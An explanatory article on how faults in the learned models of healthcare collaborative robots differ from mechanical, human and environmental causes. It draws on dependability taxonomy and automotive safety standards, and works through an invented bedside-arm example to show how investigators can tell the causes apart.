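# AI faults in collaborative healthcare robots, and how they differ from mechanical, human and environmental causes

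## What a collaborative healthcare robot is made of, and what counts as a fault

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot built to work in the same space as people, often in contact with them. In healthcare, cobots fetch supplies, exercise weak or paralysed limbs, and hold or steer instruments during surgery. Their software increasingly uses learned models, which are programs fitted to data rather than written as rules, to locate people and move around them. Such a model can give a wrong output even when every motor and sensor works, the staff follow the procedure and the room meets the maker's specifications. The cause is then an AI fault, meaning a fault in what the model has learned.

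J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented the cobot in 1996 for use in manufacturing and surgery. Their first machines could not move under their own power, so a worker pushed them while a computer steered. Cobots today can, so their makers need other ways to keep people safe. Whether these are enough depends on the job as much as on the robot. An arm that safely sorts foam chips becomes dangerous if it holds a blade. The wording of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, now reflects this. According to IDEC, a maker of automation parts, the 2025 revision drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications instead.

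*Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare* (Ait Ameur, Yang and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes four levels of how closely hospital robots share work with people. At the first, a dispensing robot coexists with pharmacists but works in a secured area of the pharmacy. At the second, a disinfection robot uses the same room as the cleaning staff, but only after they have left. At the third, courier robots work alongside kitchen staff on separate tasks. At the closest level, a person and a robot do one task together. For example, a robot that helps nurses handle patients cut the nurses' peak exertion by 51% and the twisting of their trunks by 87%. The more closely a robot works with people, the less time and distance there is between a wrong output and contact with someone's body.

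### Robots in use and robots in the laboratory

Fetching and carrying is the most ordinary of these jobs. Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm, was at 25 American hospitals in February 2026, according to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. It moves linens, lab samples and medication. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles has three, and a 528-bed hospital in Rochester, New York, has eight. Bed transport is newer. On 30 September 2026, NEURA Robotics launched a robot that moves empty hospital beds, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*.

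Moxi also has a learned part. In August 2026 its maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), began rolling out a second version with a "World Model" that learns from the whole fleet's experience and is meant to improve navigation. Andrea Thomaz, the company's founder, said the first version often had to move conservatively in crowded hallways and that the new one can move with more confidence "without compromising safety". If the company's description of its own product is right, some of the safety margin that slow movement used to provide now depends on the models being correct.

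Robots that take hold of a patient are also on the market. KUKA (2019), a German robot maker, describes ROBERT, a bedside arm from the Danish company Life Science Robotics. A nurse attaches the arm to the leg of a patient in bed, and the arm raises the leg slightly. The nurse then guides it through the therapeutic movement, which the robot stores without needing a learned model. ROBERT was in use in Denmark and Germany by 2020, according to KUKA (2020). The prototype contained an industrial arm, and the company's technical chief told Healthcare in Europe that certifying it as a medical product would have been really difficult. Its successor uses KUKA's LBR Med, a medical arm. Torque sensors in the LBR Med detect outside forces, so the arm withdraws when somebody touches it (*KUKA LBR Med first ships in September*, 2017).

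Research groups are trying to give rehabilitation robots something closer to a therapist's judgement. BruBotics, a robotics group in Brussels, has developed one with a cuff that goes around the arm or leg and is supposed to reproduce the sense of touch in a therapist's hand.

The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of 8,400 surgical robots in 2025, up 57%, based on a sample of suppliers. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, found that most surgical robots in use leave the planning and decisions to the surgeon. More independent robots are at an earlier stage. One has sewn intestine in live pigs under a surgeon's supervision, and another has carried out automated steps of an aortic repair in four patients, with a surgeon ready to take over.

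Wu and colleagues conclude that most systems still work in narrow settings, rely on fixed behaviours or need close control by a clinician. So few products yet combine contact with the patient and reliance on learned models. ROBERT holds the patient but only stores what a nurse has shown it, while Moxi does learn but is used to carry linen. Some research robots do both, such as those that have learned from visual input how to move an ultrasound probe over a patient.

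### One movement, from camera to motor

The following example of a robot that combines contact and learning is invented, as are all its figures. The robot is a bedside arm that lifts and supports a patient's forearm, for example while a nurse changes a dressing. The arm ends in a padded cradle, and each lift has six stages.

1. Sensors collect the raw data. A camera above the bed records colour and depth, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position and the load on it. This stage is hardware, with software that engineers write by hand.
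2. A perception model takes each camera image and gives out two points in space, the wrist and the elbow. This stage is nearly always learned, because rules for finding an elbow among sleeves and blankets are very hard to write.
3. A prediction model takes the last second of wrist and elbow positions and estimates where both will be half a second from now. It is usually learned, though a simple robot can do without and assume that the limb will keep its present speed.
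4. A policy, the learned model that turns what the robot senses into its next movement, proposes a small motion of the cradle, perhaps two centimetres up and one towards the patient. Many robots have a hand-written planner here instead.
5. A conventional controller converts the proposal into commands for the joints and caps speed and force. Engineers write it by hand.
6. The motors move the cradle, the forearm moves with it, and the sensors record the result. The loop then starts again, many times a second.

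Designs vary most at the fourth stage. Wu and colleagues write that rule-based planners are transparent and predictable but cope poorly with unstructured surroundings. Learned alternatives include imitation learning, in which the policy copies expert demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and reward. Many robots combine several methods. Some recent systems merge the stages. A vision-language-action model handles perception, reasoning and control in one large network, so there is no separate elbow position for an engineer to inspect.

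The controller is the oldest part of the design and the best understood. Khan, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems*, describe the usual kinds, among them impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target. In its simplest form the force is

*F* = *K* (*x*ₜ − *x*) − *D v*

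where *x*ₜ is the target position, *x* the actual position and *v* the speed of the cradle, while *K* sets the stiffness of the spring and *D* the strength of the damping. Suppose that *K* is 300 newtons per metre and the policy places the target five centimetres from a cradle at rest. The arm then pushes with 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag, and a cap of 40 newtons lets that through. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the five centimetres lead towards the right place.

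Khan and colleagues reviewed 103 studies of generative AI in collaborative robots and recommend keeping this layering, in which learned models handle prediction and adaptation while deterministic control beneath them enforces the hard limits. Products may or may not follow this recommendation.

### The four established safeguards

Factory robotics has four standard ways to protect people who share space with a robot. Each is a safety-rated function, meaning engineers build and assess it to a stated level of reliability.

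- A monitored stop halts the robot when a person enters its space and keeps it still until the person leaves.
- Hand guiding lets a person lead the robot by hand while a limit on its speed stays active.
- Speed and separation monitoring measures the distance to the person, slows the robot as that distance shrinks, and stops it below a minimum.
- Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure under thresholds that depend on the part of the body.

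Sources disagree about how many types of collaboration the 2025 standard includes. InMotion's *Cobot Safety* lists all four, whereas IBF Solutions lists three and leaves out the monitored stop. They may just be classifying the stop differently, since iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, a summary of the same edition, lists a "monitored standstill" among the general control functions.

These rules are for industrial robots. For healthcare, Ait Ameur and colleagues point to ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, and IEC 60601, which covers medical electrical equipment. The four ideas still apply, and the bedside arm would rely mostly on force limiting, because it cannot hold someone's forearm while keeping its distance.

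### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependability, the question of when people can justifiably rely on a system, distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although the words mean much the same in everyday speech. They usually cite a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes them as a chain in which a fault becomes an error when it is activated, the error becomes a failure when it propagates, and the failure can cause a fault somewhere else.

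For example, a hairline crack in one of the bedside arm's torque sensors is a fault, which may lie dormant for weeks. Then a heavy forearm flexes the sensor, and it reads 5 newtons when the true load is 20. That false reading is the error. The failure occurs when the arm presses harder than it should because its force cap relies on that reading.

The camera model can go through the same steps without any part cracking. Suppose its training images contained hardly any forearms in dark compression sleeves, although the maker's specification allows patients to wear them. This gap in the model is there from the first day but does no harm until a patient wearing such a sleeve lies down. The model then places the elbow six centimetres too close to the wrist, which is the error. The prediction model and the policy use that position without checking it, so the cradle comes up under the middle of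 the forearm and leaves the elbow unsupported. A lecture from the University of Pisa's *Dependability foundations* defines failure as the point at which a system "stops delivering the intended service". By that definition the robot arm has failed, although no part has broken and no alarm has sounded.

An error in the robot's internal state does not always cause a failure. The next camera image may give a correct elbow position before the cradle has moved noticeably, or the nurse may see the cradle heading for the wrong spot and press stop. Many such errors can therefore occur for each failure that anyone notices.

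Whether something is called a fault or a failure also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The misplaced elbow is a failure for the team that trained the camera model and an external fault for the team that built the policy. The last link in Laprie's chain allows for both descriptions. For the patient, the system is the whole robot, and the failure is what the cradle does to the arm.

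### Random and systematic faults

Engineers also classify faults by how they arise. Random hardware faults come from physical decay, such as cracked solder, worn bearings or degraded insulation. No one can predict which arm will develop one or when, but the maker can estimate how often they will occur across a thousand arms. Replacing the failed part fixes the fault.

Systematic faults are built into a product. They may start as an omission in the specification, a bug in the code or a bracket that the designer drew too thin. Every copy of the product has the same fault and will go wrong in the same circumstances. Fitting an identical spare part does not remove the fault, so somebody has to change the design. All software faults are systematic, because software does not wear out.

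A learned model is software too. If a thousand bedside arms run the same version of the camera model, all of them will tend to misplace the elbow under that dark sleeve, so the AI fault counts as systematic. The category doesn't fit perfectly, because nobody wrote the mistake and there is no faulty line of code to find. Safety standards have a separate term, functional insufficiency, for a gap in ability where nothing has broken. The failures also look random on the ward, because patients in dark sleeves arrive in no particular order. Some models add chance of their own. Generative models are inherently stochastic, as Khan and colleagues point out, so such a policy might propose a good lift on one attempt and a poor one on the next from the same starting position, though the odds of a poor lift are the same in every copy.

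When a model keeps learning after delivery, an update can spread a fault to many robots. A worn bearing affects only one robot, but if an update to a fleet-wide model like Moxi's introduced a new gap, every robot that installed the update would have it, including those that had worked well the day before.

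## How AI faults differ from mechanical, human and environmental causes

Not every list of medical robot faults needs a category for learned models. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh, 2019) considers human errors, mechanical faults and network weaknesses in a surgical robot. These categories suited the Raven II research robot in the study because its instruments followed the hand movements of a person at a console, not the output of a learned model.

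Their experiments also show that a movement reveals little about its cause. To imitate surgeons' mistakes, they altered recorded commands so that an instrument jumped to the wrong place or its gripper opened too far. They noted that the same alterations could represent mechanical faults. A robot that plans its own movements can make the same jump because a model miscalculated where to go. Telling these causes apart takes other evidence, such as how the problem develops over time and whether other robots share it.

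### The four causes compared

The table describes a typical case of each cause. Mechanical faults include faults in motors, sensors and electronics. A human cause is a mistake by someone operating, maintaining or being helped by the robot. An environmental cause is a condition in the robot's surroundings that falls outside the limits its maker specified.

| | Mechanical fault | Human cause | Environmental cause | AI fault |
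|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Wear, damage or a manufacturing defect | A slip, a misunderstanding or a skipped step | Light, clutter, noise or other conditions beyond the specification | Training data, model design or the training process |
| Change over time | Usually gets worse with use | Varies with workload and experience | Comes and goes with the conditions | Stays the same until the model changes |
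| Repeatability | Often intermittent at first, later constant | Differs between people and shifts | Returns when the condition returns | Returns with the same input, unless the model samples at random |
| Visible signs | Noise, heat, looseness, error codes | A wrong setting or missing step, often in the log | Something that a person in the room can see or measure | Often none |
| Spread across a fleet | One robot, sometimes one production batch | One person or team | Every robot in that place | Every robot with that version of the model |
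| Remedy | Repair or replacement | Training or a clearer interface | A change to the room, or keeping the robot out of it | Retraining, an added check or a narrower use |

A worn gear and a learned error differ on almost every row of the table. The gear was sound when it left the factory, and it probably gets noisy or loose before it fails. A technician can replace it, and the other arms on the ward are unaffected. A learned error is systematic, so the maker has to retrain the model or narrow the conditions in which hospitals may use it.

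No single row of the table is enough to distinguish an AI fault from the other causes, though. A supplier can ship a bad batch of sensors, which puts the same mechanical fault in hundreds of arms. A badly laid out menu can lead nurses in ten hospitals to make the same mistake. An AI fault can come and go, as a fault from a loose wire does, if only a few patients trigger it.

*UncerTax* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) makes some of the same distinctions in its taxonomy of uncertainty for robots that adapt their own behaviour. It rates machine-learning components as an internal source of uncertainty that arises at the design stage and affects the whole system. It rates hardware failure as internal too, but arising in operation and local to a component. It rates the environment and human interaction errors as external. These ratings deserve some caution, because the underlying paper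 used large language models to identify uncertainties and a few of the results are odd. For example, hardware failure appears as both deterministic and a matter of chance.

### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

Carmakers ran into this problem before the makers of hospital robots did. Their older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, in which a system fails or does something its designers did not intend. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the standard is implicitly based on the assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. Automated driving made that assumption hard to keep. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a taxonomy of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. This could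 happen even with the brakes, camera and computer all in perfect working order.

ISO 21448 covers such cases. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) describes its aim as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a system's specification or ability that can cause harm although nothing has broken. The gap can be in either place:

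- An insufficiency of specification means that the maker asked for the wrong behaviour or left something out. The makers of a bedside arm might never have said what it should do when a patient pulls away.
- A performance insufficiency means that the system cannot do well enough what the maker asked of it. A camera model that often loses the elbow under a dark sleeve has one.

An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain that the trigger is usually a combination of circumstances. When a car's detector misses an obstacle, the trigger includes the obstacle and whatever made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. They distinguish these circumstances from those that make the resulting behaviour dangerous. An obstacle's colour may mislead the camera without affecting the crash, which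 depends on other conditions, such as a slippery road. At the bedside, a dark sleeve can mislead a robot's camera, while a healing fracture under the sleeve makes any push from the robot more harmful.

Functional insufficiencies can also occur in systems without AI. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the concept to a planner that finds a car's path by mathematical optimisation, which does not depend on learning. Its examples of performance insufficiencies are limited computing performance, a radar with too short a range and the limits of the steering system. AI faults are therefore only those performance insufficiencies that come from what a model has learned and appear under conditions the maker specified.

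ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) later made the same division for AI in cars, extending ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to its functional insufficiencies. It also notes that ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on proper awareness of the surroundings. An engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance is therefore outside the scope of ISO 21448. A bedside arm depends on such awareness as much as a car does, so the concepts transfer well. Formally, however, these documents cover only road vehicles, even if robot makers borrow their vocabulary. That vocabulary may also change, since ISO listed a second edition of ISO 21448 at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

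### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) combines functional insufficiency with the older chain of fault, error and failure. The example below applies this model to the hypothetical bedside robot arm, whose specification includes patients with bandaged forearms.

1. The training data or the design of the model has a limitation. In this case the training images include very few bandaged arms.
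2. The limitation leaves an insufficiency in the trained model, which locates bare elbows well and bandaged ones badly.
3. A triggering input arrives when a patient with a bandage lies down.
4. The model gives a wrong output and puts the elbow five centimetres too high.
5. A later processing step, which should catch or correct such errors, lets this one through. Perhaps it rejects only forearms of impossible length, and this one still looks plausible.
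6. The arm makes an unsafe movement.

For Burton, a safety-related failure occurs only when later processing doesn't compensate enough for the wrong output. If a check at step 5 had rejected the elbow position and stopped the arm, the patient would have been safe despite the model's error. Faults in the hardware or in the software that runs the model can start a similar chain, but Burton leaves those to the established standards for malfunctions.

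The limitation at step 1 can take several forms. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a group mostly from the aviation, rail and car industries, separates three errors intrinsic to learning, where "error" means a distance from the ideal function, not a wrong internal state. Approximation error arises because even the best model of the chosen type may not match the true relationship between image and elbow. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of what the robot will meet. Optimisation error arises because training may stop at a worse solution than the data would have allowed. The remedy depends on the type of error. Thousands of extra pictures of bandages would reduce the estimation error but do little for a model that is too simple for the task.

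Step 4 also needs care, because one wrong output is rarely dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that safety usually depends on the pattern of errors over time. A car can brake harder after briefly failing to detect an obstacle, but it will crash if the failure continues. A bandage stays in view for the whole lift, so it may cause a model to misplace the elbow in many consecutive images.

Makers plan for occasional misses. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises road signs. One requirement is that it correctly detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. A miss in a single frame is therefore within the specification, and an investigator has to say what the maker required before calling an output wrong.

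Burton writes such a requirement as a contract between the conditions and the output:

for every input *i*:  *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *A*(*i*) means that the input meets the maker's assumptions about the operating conditions, *M*(*i*) is the system's output, and *G* is the guarantee that the output must satisfy. For the bedside arm, the maker might assume an adult forearm, bare or bandaged, in light of up to 10,000 lux, and guarantee an elbow position within two centimetres of the true one. Burton allows guarantees that tolerate some errors, for instance by limiting how many can occur in a row.

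The contract helps separate AI faults from environmental causes. If its assumptions hold and the hardware and settings are correct, but the guarantee still fails, the learned model is the likely source. If the assumptions do not hold, the guarantee does not apply, and the cause is environmental.

### One event with four possible causes

Suppose the bedside arm from the earlier example pushes with 30 newtons. It should push with 15, given a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre and a target five centimetres above the cradle. The push hurts the patient, but no alarm sounds because the force is under the 40-newton cap.

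A drifted force sensor could cause this. The controller adjusts the motors until the measured force matches its spring formula. If the sensor reads half the true force, the motors apply 30 newtons when the reading is 15. The models located the arm correctly, and the log looks normal because it records only the false reading. This is a mechanical fault, and a technician can find it by hanging a known weight on the cradle.

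The nurse might also have chosen the wrong patient profile. The profile sets the stiffness, and the one for heavy limbs doubles it to 600 newtons per metre. A displacement of five centimetres then produces a force of 30 newtons, even with every sensor and model working properly. This is a human cause, and the log records which profile was used. If the two profiles have similar names and sit next to each other on the screen, the maker has contributed to the mistake.

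In another case, low sun through the window puts 40,000 lux on the bed, four times the specified maximum. The light washes out the depth image, and the pose model (the perception model that locates the wrist and elbow) places the elbow five centimetres too high. The target moves up with it, to ten centimetres above the cradle, and 300 times 0.10 is again 30. The model's output is wrong, but the cause is environmental because the maker never claimed that the model would be right in such light.

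In the final case, the blinds are down and the light is normal. The nurse has chosen the correct profile, and the force sensor passes its test. The patient's forearm is bandaged, which the specification allows. The pose model still puts the elbow five centimetres too high, which is an AI fault, and the arm pushes with 30 newtons.

The log could record identical elbow positions, targets and forces for the sunlit arm and the bandaged arm. To tell an environmental cause from an AI fault, an investigator would also need to know the light level, whether the arm was bandaged, and the maker's specification.

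### Replaying the event

The definition of an AI fault suggests a test, because an investigator can check the hardware, the conditions and the procedure in turn.

The investigator tests the hardware first, by running the logged images and settings through the same version of the software on an arm known to be sound. The arm presses against a dummy forearm fitted with its own force gauge. If a drifted sensor was the cause, the gauge now shows 15 newtons, whereas in the other three cases it shows 30 again. The investigator then compares the light and the patient with the specification to identify the sunlight case, and the nurse's actions with the procedure to identify the case where the wrong profile was used.

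If none of the three checks explains the wrong push, the software is at fault, but the cause may be an ordinary bug in the controller rather than an AI fault. To tell which, the investigator has to go through the stages in order and find the first wrong output. If the pose model produced it, the fault is in what the model learned. If the pose was right and a hand-written conversion then doubled the distance, it is an ordinary software fault, which the four-way comparison doesn't cover. If the robot runs everything through one large network, the investigator can trace the fault to the network but not to a stage within it.

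Replay also cannot detect a faulty camera. If a scratched lens produced bad images, a sound arm will make the same mistake when it receives them. The investigator therefore has to test the original camera or compare its images with those from another sensor. In Hawkins's example, a processing stage ahead of the model can reject images with too little light, too much noise or dead pixels. A record of the images such a stage accepted would help to rule out the camera.

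Replay is impossible if the robot saved the elbow positions but not the images the pose model used to estimate them. The maker may also have updated the model since the event, so the log has to identify the version that was running, and the maker has to keep that version.

Random sampling can also make an AI fault hard to reproduce. Suppose a policy chooses its proposed actions partly at random and gives a bad lift once in 50 attempts from the same starting position. The chance that 100 replays all look fine is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. With 300 replays it falls to about 0.2%. If the log includes the random numbers, the investigator can repeat the exact draw without running hundreds of replays.

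Even a model without deliberate randomness may not produce exactly the same output on another computer. Delseny and colleagues mention the effects of floating-point arithmetic and the predictability of response times as concerns when deploying a model in a real system. A rounding difference seldom matters, but it can change which elbow position the model chooses when two score almost the same. Once the replayed arm moves differently from the original, the recorded images no longer show what its camera would see, so the replay stops reproducing the original event.

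### The objection that every AI error has an outside trigger

The sunlight and the bandage may not differ in kind. Both were outside the robot and reached it through the camera. Without either one, the arm would have pressed with the correct force. Every error of a learned model needs some input to trigger it, so an engineer could describe every AI fault as an environmental cause and leave the fourth column of the table empty.

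The problem with this argument is that it applies equally to mechanical faults. The cracked torque sensor also needed a heavy forearm to trigger a failure, but nobody would conclude that the forearm caused it, because the robot's arm is meant to support forearms. ISO 21448 has separate terms for the insufficiency and the trigger because a dangerous event needs both, so identifying one doesn't rule out the other.

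The sunlight is an environmental cause and the bandage failure is an AI fault, because the maker specified to the hospital that the arm could handle bandaged patients but not 40,000 lux. This distinction also matches who can fix each problem. The hospital can lower a blind, but it can't stop bandaging forearms, so the maker has to change the model or withdraw the claim about bandaged patients.

That answer requires a specification that covers the condition in question. Suppose the robot arm fails on a forearm under a glossy transparent film dressing, and the specification mentions only arms that are "bare or bandaged". It is unclear whether a film dressing counts as a bandage, so in Burton's notation, nobody has settled whether *A*(*i*) holds. The replay test can't settle it, because the second check compares the conditions with a specification that doesn't address them.

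The label then depends on who was responsible for that condition. If the maker had a duty to anticipate common dressings, leaving this one out was an insufficiency of specification, and the failure was caused by the design. If the hospital had agreed to ask the maker before using the arm with new materials, the film dressing looks more like an environmental cause, or the failure to ask looks like a human one. The physical events are the same in either case, so someone has to decide which cause to name. The definition of a fault that Delseny and colleagues adopt from Laprie allows for this judgment, since it describes a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of a change in the system's state that may lead to failure.

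Koopman and Widen describe arguments of this kind about cars. In one case, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which also hit them and stopped. The robotaxi then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen call it highly problematic to move a vehicle without first finding out where the injured person is. They also discuss a driving system that has been involved in repeated collisions with stopped and crossing vehicles. Its manufacturer says drivers are supposed to avoid such situations themselves.

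Koopman and Widen argue that a system must enforce its own operating limits unless someone else has taken on that job. Traditional safety engineering often leaves the limits to human judgement, as when a pilot stays out of extreme weather, but few nurses have a light meter to check whether a room is too bright for a robot. If Koopman and Widen are right, the bedside arm should detect that the light is too strong and refuse to start. The maker would then be partly responsible even in this clear environmental case, because it specified a limit without building anything to enforce it.

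The definition also gives makers an easy way to relabel a fault. If, after the event with the bandage, the maker removes bandaged arms from the specification but leaves the model unchanged, the next such event will count as an environmental cause, or as a human one if the nurse should have known about the change. Narrowing the specified use protects patients only if the robot then stops lifting bandaged limbs. Anyone counting AI faults across several years or makers therefore needs to know which specification applied at the time.

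In *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024) attribute most failure situations in healthcare to unexpected circumstances, in which small variations in the system's inputs or conditions affect how it performs. They give no count and cite no study for this, so it is best read as the judgement of two researchers who work on assistive robots.

Even if they are right, their claim doesn't show which of the four causes is the most common, because a situation can be unexpected for the robot and still fall within its specification. In one of their scenarios, a robot fetching a person's medicine finds several boxes in the same place and asks for help, which is the safe thing to do. If it had picked the wrong box, the cause would depend on what the maker had specified. If the robot was supposed to tell medicines apart by their labels, a misread label would be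 an AI fault. If the instructions required staff to leave only one box on the shelf, the second box would be a human cause. If the maker had never thought about multiple boxes, the cause would be an insufficiency of specification.

### Borderline cases

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It often develops after delivery, for instance when a hospital changes its supplier and gets blue bandages instead of white ones. If the specification allows bandaged arms without mentioning colour, the model should have handled the blue bandages, and the failure is an AI fault even though the surroundings changed and the model did not. The fault was dormant until the new bandages arrived. A shift to something outside the specification, such as using a robot arm specified for adults on small children, would be an environmental cause,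 and also a human cause if staff ignored the age limit.

A shift can also cause harm by making existing cases more common. Suppose 2% of the lifts on a general ward involve a bandaged arm, and the model misplaces one bandaged elbow in 20. One lift in every 1,000 then goes wrong. If the hospital moves the robot to a burns unit where 60% of the lifts involve a bandaged arm, the rate rises to 30 in every 1,000. The specification covered these patients from the start, so these are AI faults too, although the hospital's decision made them thirty times as frequent.

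Mislabelled training data begin with a human mistake. For example, an annotator marking elbows in thousands of pictures may have clicked on the edge of the bandage each time. The result is still an AI fault, because the annotator was not operating or maintaining the robot and was not a patient. The mistake became part of the product before delivery, just as a designer's mistake becomes part of a bracket that is too thin. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that "fault" and "error" do not have consistent meanings across standards. It follows a definition in which errors can be human actions and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. By that definition, the annotator's click is the error and the resulting flaw in the model is the fault, so the error comes before the fault, whereas Laprie's chain puts the fault first.

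A failing memory chip can corrupt a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. The pose model may then start misplacing elbows, which looks exactly like an AI fault from the outside. It is a mechanical fault, because the hardware changed a weight that was correct after training. Burton and Hawkins both distinguish faults in the computing platform from insufficiencies in the model. The replay test can also separate them, provided that the investigator loads the weights from the maker's original release, because copying them from the damaged robot would transfer the fault to the sound one.

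Deliberately misleading inputs are harder to classify. Someone might stick a printed pattern on a bed rail that makes the pose model detect an elbow there. Burton treats such manipulation as a test of a model's robustness, alongside natural disturbances such as sensor noise and bad weather. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, according to its Swedish edition, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten* (2022). The two positions are compatible because the attack is a security matter, while the model's weakness to it is an insufficiency that the maker may be able to reduce. "Human cause" would be a poor label, since an attacker is not a nurse or patient who made a mistake. If a similar pattern on a hospital blanket happened to have the same effect, there would be no attacker, and the event would be an ordinary AI fault.

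Staff may also trust a wrong output. For example, the arm's screen may mark the model's estimate of the elbow's position, which a nurse has to confirm before the lift. The marker is five centimetres off, but the nurse has confirmed hundreds of correct ones and presses the button. The initial cause is the AI fault, which put the marker in the wrong place. The nurse's confirmation is a contributing human cause if the procedure required a careful look and the mistake was visible on the screen. If the display was too small to show a five-centimetre error, the nurse followed the procedure correctly and the confirmation step was a weak safeguard.

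The maker should have foreseen that a nurse might confirm a lift in a hurry. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that such misuse can either trigger dangerous behaviour or make it harder for people to control. A nurse who confirms without looking makes dangerous behaviour harder to control, because the button was the last chance to stop the lift before the arm moved.

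## How a learned perception model fails while every part works

Developers trained the bedside arm's pose model on thousands of pictures with the joints marked, adjusting its weights until its predictions came close to the marks. An AI fault can start with any of the factors that determine how well the model works on the ward: which patients and scenes were in the pictures, who marked them, what the training procedure rewarded, and how the model handles a patient unlike any in the pictures.

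### From training pictures to a wrong output

Pictures of patients in bed with accurately marked joints are scarce, partly because blankets hide the reflective markers that researchers often film to establish where a joint is. Motion sensors strapped to the body work under a blanket, but *BlanketGen2-Fit3D* (Karácsony, Carmona and Cunha, 2025) notes that they are uncomfortable and tend to shift against the bed. Developers therefore often start from public collections of everyday photographs. Two widely used collections, COCO and MPII, include only able-bodied people with a complete set of joints, according to *InclusiveVidPose* (Du, Ying and colleagues, 2026). *AJAHR* (2025) cites a review of 704 public datasets of human movement, none of which showed people with disabilities playing sport or doing daily tasks.

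People make the marks, and they can be wrong or unsure. A hidden limb can look the same as a missing one in a single photograph, so Du and colleagues labelled video, where a change of viewpoint usually shows which it is. They had 12 annotators, trained by a specialist who classifies para-athletes, and sent a batch back for correction if more than a fifth of the sampled points failed a check. For *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two biomechanics experts labelled each image independently. They agreed on 94.0% of the samples, a third expert settled another 5.8%, and the team discarded the rest.

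Even a careful annotator can produce a false label if the labelling scheme has no way to record the truth. COCO's scheme cannot record that a joint does not exist, as Qi and colleagues point out, so an annotator has to mark an elbow somewhere on a prosthetic arm that has none. Schemes can also define the same joint's position differently. Karácsony and colleagues worked with one dataset that marks the hip on the axis around which the leg turns and another that marks it on the outside of the body. If the bedside arm's camera team marked the bony tip of the elbow and the policy team assumed the centre of the joint, the cradle would be a few centimetres off on every patient, even though both teams had worked carefully.

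Training then turns each wrong answer into a penalty and adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty, which rare cases hardly affect. Qi and colleagues found that prosthetic elbows accounted for 0.19% of the elbow labels in an earlier dataset made specifically for people with limb differences. A model could mislabel all of them and still label 99.81% of elbows correctly.

Their remedy was to weight each type of joint by the inverse square root of how often it occurs:

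*w* ∝ 1 / √*N*

where *N* is the number of labels of that type. If all the other elbows in the dataset were natural, a prosthetic elbow would count √(99.81 / 0.19), or about 23 times, as much as a natural one. Prosthetic elbows would then carry about 4% of the total weight instead of 0.19%, which is a large change but still leaves natural elbows with nearly all of it. The team also used an image generator to make new pictures of people with prostheses, discarding about 62% of the results for flaws such as implausible devices. This raised the share of prosthetic elbows to 5.81%.

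The usual penalty also scores each joint separately, so it does not discourage a model from predicting a natural wrist on an arm that ends above the elbow. Qi and colleagues added a term that penalises such impossible combinations. They report that their approach improved the classification of prosthetic joints by 2% to 6%.

After training, the model applies the same weights to every image, including images of patients unlike any it was trained on. Unless its developers have added a way to decline, it will always produce an elbow position. Many pose models have also learned how joints usually relate to each other, so they can place a hidden elbow from the positions of the shoulder and hand. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation* that such models cannot represent bodies outside the range they learned from. Methods without this built-in anatomy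 can reconstruct a prosthesis of any shape, but they often fail when something hides the limb. The learned anatomy that helps a model locate a patient's arm under a blanket therefore also makes it give an amputee a standard arm.

*Surg-R1* (2026) tested general-purpose models on images of gallbladder operations at Renji Hospital. The models had to identify which instrument was doing what to which tissue, and when the tissue or lighting was unfamiliar, they fell back on combinations that are common in surgery. The paper also presents a competing model, so its comparison deserves some caution. But training to minimise average error would be expected to produce this tendency, because the most common answer is the safest guess when an image gives little information. *RobustSurg* (2025) reports that surgical images differ between hospitals in colour, camera orientation, and the type and vendor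 of the instruments, all of which can occur when the equipment is working properly.

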